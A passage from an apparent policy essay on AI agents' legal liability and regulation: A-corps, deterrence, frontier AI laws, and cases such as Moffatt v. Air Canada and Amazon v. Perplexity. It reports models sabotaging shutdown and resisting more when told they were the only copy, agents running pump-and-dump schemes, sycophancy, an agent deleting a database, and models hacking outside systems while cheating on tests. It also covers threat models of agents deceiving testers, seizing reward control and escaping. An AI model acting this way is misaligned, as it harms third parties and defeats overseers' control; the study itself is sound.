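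The A-corp also meets two of the objections to treating software as a legal agent, namely that a program cannot legally consent and has no assets to pay with. Because an A-corp is a legal person with its own property, it could agree to act for a user, owe that user fiduciary duties and compensate the user for breaching them.

Keeping the same defendant does not guarantee deterrence. Suppose the managing system breaks the law in March, a successor replaces it in April, and a court fines the company in June. The fine could have deterred the first system only if that system had a goal that the company would keep pursuing without it. Arbel and colleagues distinguish between a system that aims for users to get help and one that aims to help them itself. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already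 resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that they were the only copy and would never run again. This suggests that the survival of copies affects how some models behave, though they may have been trying only to finish their task.

The human owner is another weak point. Salib and Goldstein argued that contracts give an AI system no incentive if its owner can take the proceeds. But the owner of an A-corp can take the proceeds as a dividend and close the company. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and reply that a sensible owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Few owners would pay for goals that they do not share and may not know.

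Competition also eliminates the A-corps that lose money, which are not necessarily the ones that break the law. Arbel and colleagues themselves mention trading agents that developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, driving up a share's price to sell at the top, although nobody had asked them to. If nobody detects such a scheme, the A-corp behind it grows richer and outlasts its honest competitors.

### Whether penalties can steer a machine

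All three proposals assume that rules or penalties can change what a machine does. Lemley and Casey's observation that robots pursue whatever they are programmed to pursue, which may not be money, seems to count against this. Arbel and colleagues answer that a system that plans well will avoid losing money even if it doesn't value money for its own sake, because almost any goal requires resources. But a penalty will deter the system only if it also has information about the penalty, assigns it a high enough probability to matter, and has goals that extend beyond the date of the fine. If an AI agent's only task is to book a flight by noon, for example, the prospect of its company going bankrupt at one o'clock gives it no reason to act differently.

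Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation in which language models adapt their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. This is some evidence that models can take penalties into account. In a real business, though, the agent would have to find out about the law on its own while doing another task.

Training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT that received rewards for pleasing users and became so sycophantic that it encouraged them to pursue dangerous ideas.

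Rewards shape these models, but the reward here was a training score, and a fine comes after release. A fine could shape a model in the same way only if the developer turned court judgments into training scores. Training a model to obey the law could also fail, because the model might learn to satisfy whoever grades its obedience and behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, has a similar doubt about the whole proposal. She finds the legal side workable and points to a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. But she argues that alignment research undermines the assumption that developers can build in lasting compliance.

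Courts punish offenders partly to deter others. AI agents that work together might also learn from one another and copy cheating that goes unpunished. To find out whether fines would stop them, researchers would have to vary the size and probability of a fine taken from an agent's own resources, and count how often that agent and those watching it broke the rules.

Such copying would be especially dangerous inside an A-corp, where one manager may direct hundreds of helpers. If the manager accepts a single dishonest result, cheating could spread through the company long before the first case reaches a court. So the threat of a lawsuit would help only if it made the manager check its helpers' work from the start.

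### Who would be left to punish

Supporters of legal personality for machines often point out that companies are not human either. Arbel and colleagues recall that many jurists were scandalised when the law first recognised companies, which had no soul to damn and no body to kick. But companies have always acted through human officeholders. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves observe that the law regulates companies by regulating the people who act for them, and Delaware, where many American companies are registered, still requires directors to be human. A court can fine a company that poisons a river, question its directors and send a guilty manager to prison. If software manages the company, the court can still fine it but has no manager to imprison.

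Arbel and colleagues reply that every A-corp would have a human owner on record. If people register their agents, this solves Rajagopalan's problem of AI agents with no identifiable human behind them. But the owner need not be an officeholder. Someone who put up the money and left the rest to software may be unable to explain the company's actions to a court, and may have done nothing that deserves punishment.

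LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) went further and argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, because they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people will use AI agents anyway and that a company with a disclosed owner is easier to police than an anonymous program. LoPucki also feared that such companies would move to the least regulated countries. Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by controlling access to large markets and computing power, which would require the main suppliers to cooperate.

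Another fear is that successful A-corps would come to own much of the economy, or that an AI system would behave well only until it was rich enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can tax an A-corp's assets and confiscate them if it breaks the law, and that other A-corps would help stop an attack on the legal order they profit from. The last point depends on the other A-corps not sharing the attacker's goals, but many of them might run on copies of the same model.

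The most practical objection is that owners would use the machine's company to avoid liability. Suppose the bicycle shops had put their purchasing agent in an A-corp with 10,000 in assets. The injured driver, who has lost 200,000, could collect only 10,000 from it. If the law instead made the shops vicariously liable for their software, they would owe the full amount. Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps.

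Arbel and colleagues point out that owners would often still be liable under existing law. A court can hold an owner liable for a company's debts if the owner gave it too little money for its risks, mixed its assets with their own or used it to hide a fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongs they ordered and for their own carelessness in creating a dangerous system. If experience showed these rules were not enough, Arbel and colleagues would accept wider liability and, in the extreme case, unlimited liability.

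These exceptions help the driver least if the shops were careful and gave the A-corp what seemed a reasonable sum. A legislature could require each A-corp to hold capital or insurance in proportion to the danger of its work, which would also give the A-corp more to lose. But somebody would have to assess the danger before the AI agent started work, and again whenever the agent changed.

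## Fifth view: supervise machines before they cause harm

Regulators inspect new aircraft and medicines before companies may sell them. Supporters of the fifth view want comparable checks on the most capable AI systems and on the companies that build them. The other four views mostly concern who pays after an accident, and for some accidents that may be too late.

### Why paying afterwards may deter too little

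Like the bicycle company, even a very large developer can cause more harm than it could pay for. A developer worth 50 billion might run a system with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 500 billion in damage. The expected harm is 500 million a year, so society would gain from a precaution that removed the risk for 100 million. But the developer can lose no more than its 50 billion, which makes its expected loss only 50 million a year, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. If victims could trace the damage to the developer only half the time, its expected loss would fall to 25 million. An inspector can require the precaution without waiting for the damage or tracing it to anyone.

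Courts are also slow. PocketOS's coding agent erased the company's database in about nine seconds, before any judge could have intervened. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, fears far larger accidents. He warned in September 2026 that in as little as six months AI agents might be able to shut down the internet, causing billions of dollars in damage (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

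In the worst case, nobody would be able to sue. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. They want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI, and to halt development if a system shows worrying abilities.

Acting in advance also has a drawback, because the regulator has to know which precautions work. A company that fears a lawsuit chooses its own precautions, and usually knows its system better than any regulator does.

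### Agents that nobody can test safely

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) makes the strictest proposal. It concerns "long-term planning agents", which choose among plans according to how well each should serve a goal over a long period. Many of them would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to get high scores. A sufficiently capable agent trained this way might score best by taking control of whatever awards the score. It would then have an incentive to deceive people who tried to stop it, and to escape their control if it got the opportunity.

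Ordinary safety tests are unlikely to reveal this. A tester might put the agent in a copy of a company's network to see whether it will disable the monitoring software. If the agent can tell that the network is a copy, it has reason to behave well, and the tester learns nothing about what it would do on the real one. If the tester gives it access to the real network, an agent that fails the test has actually escaped. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, although in that case engineers had written the software that recognised the test. The agent's written reasoning is not a reliable check either.

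Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Developers would have to report which of these resources they have and how they are using them. Somebody would have to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable", and Cohen and colleagues distrust testing as a way to decide. Controlling resources avoids some of this difficulty, since an inspector can count computer chips without the agent's cooperation. But the count becomes a worse guide to capability as developers learn to build capable systems with fewer chips.

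No American legislature has enacted the ban. Several states have adopted reporting duties similar to the milder half of the proposal, but those duties apply to large models in general. Developers have since given AI systems longer and more demanding work. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that the industry has reached a stage where AI does most of the work of developing new AI while people supervise.

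### Knowing who sent the agent

For less extreme systems, supervisors mainly need records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines several ways to produce them. An agent identifier is a label that lets others know they are dealing with an AI agent, and which one. It can link to details such as the developer's name. An activity log records what the agent received, what it produced and which tools it used, so that an investigator can reconstruct events later. An investigator who has a log but no identifier may learn that some program sent 5,000 false invoices but not whose program it was. Software can also monitor the agent as it works and flag suspicious steps.

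An identifier does not prove authority, because anyone can sign an email "purchasing agent for the bicycle shops". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which outsiders can check that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The system would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that already let users log in and give an app permission to read their calendar, for example. Today a user might instead paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, which works only if the agent obeys and nobody tricks it.

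Under authenticated delegation, the bicycle shops' AI agent might buy brake pads as follows:

1. The shops' purchasing manager logs in and signs a digital credential. It names the manager and the AI agent, and permits orders for spare parts from one supplier, up to 2,000 each, until 30 June.
2. The agent orders brake pads for 1,400 and sends the credential with the order.
3. The supplier's server checks the signature against a public key, a published code that matches the secret one used to sign. If someone has changed the limit to 20,000, the signature no longer matches. The server also checks that the credential is still valid and that the order came from the agent it names.
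4. The order is within the limit, so the supplier accepts it and charges a card that the shops have stored with a payment service. The agent never sees the card number.
5. Both companies log the order, the credential and the time.

If the shops later deny authorising the order, the supplier can produce the signed permission. If the agent had tried to spend 2,600, the server would have blocked it. This largely solves the problem of the supplier who receives emails from "Sam, purchasing assistant" and has to guess how much Sam may spend.

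The credential can also list what an agent cannot do. In an example from South and colleagues, a doctor's AI agent logs into a medical portal that treats it as able to use every record. The agent reads only text, so it skips a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it did not use all the available information. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

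None of this shows that an authorised action is honest or wise. The agent that shipped lithium batteries as "bicycle parts" had permission to book transport, and even a perfect log of its bookings would record the false description. Someone would have to compare the log with the parcels to discover the batteries. Users who run agents on their own computers may also leave out the identifier, unless websites and suppliers refuse to deal with unlabelled agents. A full log of a personal assistant's actions also reveals a great deal about its user, so someone has to decide who may read it.

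### What three states require of developers

American states have so far concentrated on the companies that build the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

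New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it also applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

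These laws have much in common with each other and with rules abroad. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign approaches and repeatedly finds the same measures, including safety frameworks, publication (often redacted) and risk assessments. In effect, the laws treat the developer as a delegate whom the public cannot observe.

| Duty | Agency problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
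|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Hidden information about the developer's precautions | Whether the developer follows its framework |
| Report serious incidents | Hidden action, once something has gone wrong | Incidents the developer misses or misjudges |
| Protect whistleblowers (California) | Hidden information that employees have | Dangers that no employee has noticed |
| Commission independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | Hidden action, through outside monitoring | An auditor's wish to keep the client |

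The laws barely regulate the relationship between a user and an AI agent. The bicycle shops still cannot tell whether their agent favours a supplier that pays its developer, how much authority it has, or which other agents it has hired. A fine paid to the state does not compensate the van driver whom the battery burned. The fine is also small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue, so embarrassment and investors' attention probably deter more than the penalty does. The laws' effects will also depend heavily on how officials apply them, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) predicts that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

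### Amodei's plan

Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency laws were not enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted governments to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that would also cover models a company never releases. He still rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he thinks companies can build it safely.

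As Parekh describes the plan, developers would have to assess the risks each time a frontier model began training or internal use, since an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or stop a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do. An agency would also hold back any model whose safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train.

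The newest element is a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model, before it could use that model to improve the next one. The wait addresses self-modification in which a system helps build its successor. If a new model has learned to conceal failed tests and immediately starts preparing its successor's training data, the fault may spread before anyone finds it. The matter is pressing for Anthropic because the AI safety nonprofit METR found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

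The slowdown from the wait would depend on the length of each development cycle. If a company needs 120 days to turn one model into the next, it produces about three generations a year. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and cut the number to about 1.7. The true effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and Parekh notes that it may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The company has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, and they bind nobody else. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but their essay gave the government no role in enforcing them.

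Amodei's plan and the *Science* proposal differ most over testing. Amodei would let development continue as long as evaluators are satisfied with the safeguards. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent can pass any test that is safe to run. If they are right, testing such an agent for 90 days will reveal no more than testing it for 14 days.

### Whose interests the rules would serve

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning that an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses the rules against competitors. This is also an agency problem, since the regulator is supposed to work for the public. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that the companies don't need to capture a regulator because they are writing the rules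 themselves.

Sacks had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Anthropic's conduct lends some support to both sides. It postponed a model without waiting for a law, but the 14 days it imposed on itself are far less than its own head recommends for everyone.

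Ferguson, the FTC chair, objected to a different part of Amodei's campaign, his September request for an antitrust exemption that would let companies slow down together. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors to coordinate. Ferguson said he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but he replied that companies wanting both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration took much the same position.

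Ferguson is right to be suspicious of the exemption, because competitors allowed to agree on a slower pace could also use their meetings to agree on prices. But if Congress imposed the wait, companies could obey it without any agreement between them, so they would not need an exemption. Some people with no AI company to protect also want binding rules. Cohen and colleagues asked for stricter ones two years before Amodei's essay. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called the large technology companies' attempts to regulate themselves "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

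The barrier to entry would depend on which companies the rules cover. A $2 million audit costs 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, and 20 percent for one earning $10 million. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would therefore apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending, as Quartz (2026) reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which also favours regulating frontier developers in advance, counts only five to ten of them in the United States.

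According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them. A large customer might, for instance, demand the same paperwork from every supplier. The thresholds also exempt a small company that turns somebody else's model into a careless AI agent, even though PocketOS shows how much damage an agent can do at a small firm.

### Regulators who rely on the companies

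An AI company knows what its unreleased models can do, while a regulator mostly knows what the company has reported, much as Arrow's planners rely on factory managers who understate their capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related weakness in a proposed federal framework. A government centre called CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an understaffed centre would do little to delay releases. The institute suggests that government assessors might work faster than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

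One response is to require companies to report incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that European reporting rules are partly meant to reduce companies' information advantage, and that the European Commission interprets them as covering cybersecurity breaches. However, the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and companies can report only the incidents they notice.

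Embedded evaluators would depend less on what the company chooses to report. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also send them away, so there is good reason to require access by law. Access would not guarantee that anyone acted on the evaluators' findings. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its government supervisors had identified some of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

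## Who has been held responsible when machines went wrong

Courts in Canada, Singapore and the United States have started to decide who must pay for the damage when supervision fails. The cases involved a chatbot, trading programs, hiring software and a shopping assistant, and none of the judges treated the software as a person or a legal agent.

### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights between Vancouver and Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot said that travellers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the site, which correctly stated that Air Canada did not grant the fare after the trip. Moffatt paid about 1,640 Canadian dollars for the flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

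Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

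Air Canada's argument would also have failed under the law of agency. A principal is normally liable when an agent misinforms a customer in the course of the job, so the airline would have had to compensate the customer if a ticket clerk had given the same wrong answer.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone who owes the listener a duty of care carelessly makes a false statement, and that the listener reasonably relies on it. Rivers did not need an explanation of how the chatbot had arrived at its answer to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

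The same rule would not help every customer. A passenger whom the chatbot promised free flights for life could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on that promise. An airline might also escape liability if it showed that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and that only one answer in 100,000 was wrong. Under the third view, which treats software like an employee, that airline would still have to pay. Rivers did not have to choose between the two rules because Air Canada offered little evidence about its chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

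### Programs that traded at absurd prices

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using a program that based its prices on the other orders. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders, had set the program to offer ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate, when it found too few orders.

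In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine's staff cut the exchange's own trading program off from outside price data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software calculated that two customers trading on credit no longer had enough collateral, so it closed their positions by buying ether at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for around 12 bitcoin.

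Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. A contract can be void for mistake if one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same result, so the majority asked what its programmer, Boonen, had known or believed from when he wrote it until the trades. He had not set the fallback price believing that only someone making a mistake would accept it. The majority also thought that the two customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the sale. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

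Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. In his view, the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that such a trader would have recognised a serious error.

Mance's test seems better suited to machines. Under the majority's rule, a programmer who never considers when a fallback price might apply has no guilty knowledge, so a firm can profit from not thinking about it. Mance's test resembles Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, which compares behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done. The drawback is that traders would know less about which completed trades a court might undo.

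The majority's rule also applies only if the programmer settled the program's behaviour in advance. Simon Thorley, the trial judge, expressly left open how the law should treat a computer with "a mind of its own". If B2C2's program had learned from experience to ask for 10 bitcoin, Boonen's beliefs when he wrote it would have been little help.

### The vendor of hiring software

Air Canada and B2C2 used programs in their own business, whereas Workday supplies hiring software to other companies, which make the job offers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system without success.

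American discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, refused to dismiss the main claims in Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. If Mobley's account was true, employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and passing others on, which their own staff used to do. He received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no recruiter had read the application. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants as its user instructs. She wrote that treating decisions by software differently from decisions by people would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

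In Mobley's theory, the employers' agent is Workday, a company that can consent to a task and pay damages. The ruling is therefore compatible with DeMott's position that software cannot be a legal agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) instead describes the screening tool as the agent. Victims normally rely on agency to hold the principal liable, but Mobley relies on it to hold Workday liable, because its product may have screened him for dozens of employers.

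The judge has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states and other countries instead.

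The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the group of 15,000, arguing that there is no evidence its AI features scored or ranked most of them. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

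Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the decisions, because its customers turn on and configure the features and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It argues that a court could therefore judge whether it acted as an employer's agent only one job at a time. Its account may be right for some employers. But if the judge accepts the argument, thousands of applicants would each have to prove what happened to a single application, and few could afford to.

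Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the feature could change how often each outcome occurs. Suppose employers without the feature reject 95 of every 100 older applicants and employers with it reject 97. Almost every older applicant in both groups would report a rejection, yet the feature would have cut their chance of success from 5 percent to 3. Detecting that difference requires rejection rates for older applicants, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages.

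### Whose visit to the shop

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon did not want the assistant in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. In November Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar Californian hacking statute.

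In Amazon's case, the user had given the assistant permission, but Amazon, which owns the site, had refused it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a site can revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 the trial judge in Amazon's case followed similar reasoning and granted an injunction against the assistant.

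Perplexity appealed. Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested viewing the case as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker noted that the statute dates from 1986 and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the judges set the injunction aside without having to answer that question. A plaintiff seeking damages under the Act must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges thought Amazon would probably fail to meet the first requirement, because Perplexity had not accessed anything.

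When a user asks Comet for a product, its assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The user's own browser requests each page from Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company. The judges held that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the judges in that case had assumed that the company had entered Facebook's servers.

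Here a federal appeals court applied the instrument view to a current AI agent. Regulators such as Ferguson like that view because it stops companies from blaming their machines. In this case it helped the company that built the agent, because a tool's user is not always its maker.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users into criminals. But if the user is the one entering the site, the user is also the obvious person to sue or prosecute once the owner has objected. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this problem in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate users through its terms of service.

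The result might be reversed if the browser ran on Perplexity's servers, because the requests to Amazon would then come from Perplexity, although the user might notice no difference. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Ropes & Gray add that a court might take a different view of an assistant that needs less direction from its user.

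Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued, in MLex's (2026) summary, that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents in their systems. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court eleven days later. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that information from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The ruling rests on what those servers do, so proof of this could matter a good deal.

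Amazon now relies mainly on contract law. The day before the new complaint, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach the conditions its customers have accepted. Contract claims can be effective. According to Ropes & Gray, the networking site LinkedIn lost a hacking claim on appeal against hiQ, a company that collected data from its pages. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

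### Three incidents of 2026

In all four lawsuits, the two sides were connected, at least indirectly. Moffatt was a customer, B2C2 and Quoine had a contract, Mobley applied through Workday's system, and Comet's users had accounts with Amazon, so a court could start from a promise, a hiring statute or a set of terms. In two of the year's best-known incidents, however, the software harmed an organisation that had never agreed to deal with it.

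PocketOS is the exception, because it was using the coding agent that deleted its data in April. The company bore the loss, as did, indirectly, the car rental businesses that depended on its software. A company soon notices that its database is missing, so no outsider had to report the incident. No court has ruled on who should pay. A claim by PocketOS against its suppliers would depend largely on their contracts, and software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability. If the cap were a year's fees of 2,400 and the damage came to 100,000, PocketOS would bear 97,600. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, notes that such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators". A rental business that never accepted the cap could therefore bring its own claim.

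Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models, while trying to cheat on a security test in July, surprised the people running it by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The incident became public that month and prompted Anthropic to examine its own past tests. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three other companies' systems. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), those cases came to light only because Anthropic went back to look, so nobody had known earlier that there was anything to punish.

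An OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Incident | Who bore the loss | Who learned of it, and when | What followed |
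|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of PocketOS's data, April | PocketOS and the businesses relying on it | PocketOS, from its own missing data | No court ruling |
| Breach of the Medicare portal, June | The Australian government, with minor direct effects | The government, in September | Plans for stricter rules |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | The public, within the month | A Senate hearing and an FTC investigation |

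California's and New York's reporting laws would probably not have shortened the delay in Australia. Both concern serious incidents and require a report to the state's own authorities. A breach abroad with minor effects may not qualify, and even if it did, the victim would have to wait for someone to pass the report on.

### Hacking without a hacker

Most lawyers expect no criminal charges over the Hugging Face intrusion, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access and nobody at OpenAI decided to break in. Some commentators found this hard to reconcile with the case of Robert Morris, who in 1988 released a program that spread from computer to computer and disabled part of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the same Act even though he had not meant to cause the damage. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only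 that he intended the access, not the harm. The cases differ because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their models to stay inside a test.

The Act's provision on reckless damage does not fill this gap, because it also requires intentional access. A company can therefore be reckless about whether its models will escape from a test without committing that offence.

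In the summer's Amazon case, somebody plainly intended to visit the store, and the parties fought over whether that visit belonged to the user or to Perplexity. In the summer's other dispute, the Hugging Face case, no outside user was involved, so a court could more easily attribute the access to OpenAI, and the statute's "whoever" includes companies. But the court would find no intention behind the access. Techdirt remarks that under the Ninth Circuit's ruling a person always does the accessing, and the difficulty is finding out which person. The Hugging Face case shows that this person may also not have known about the access.

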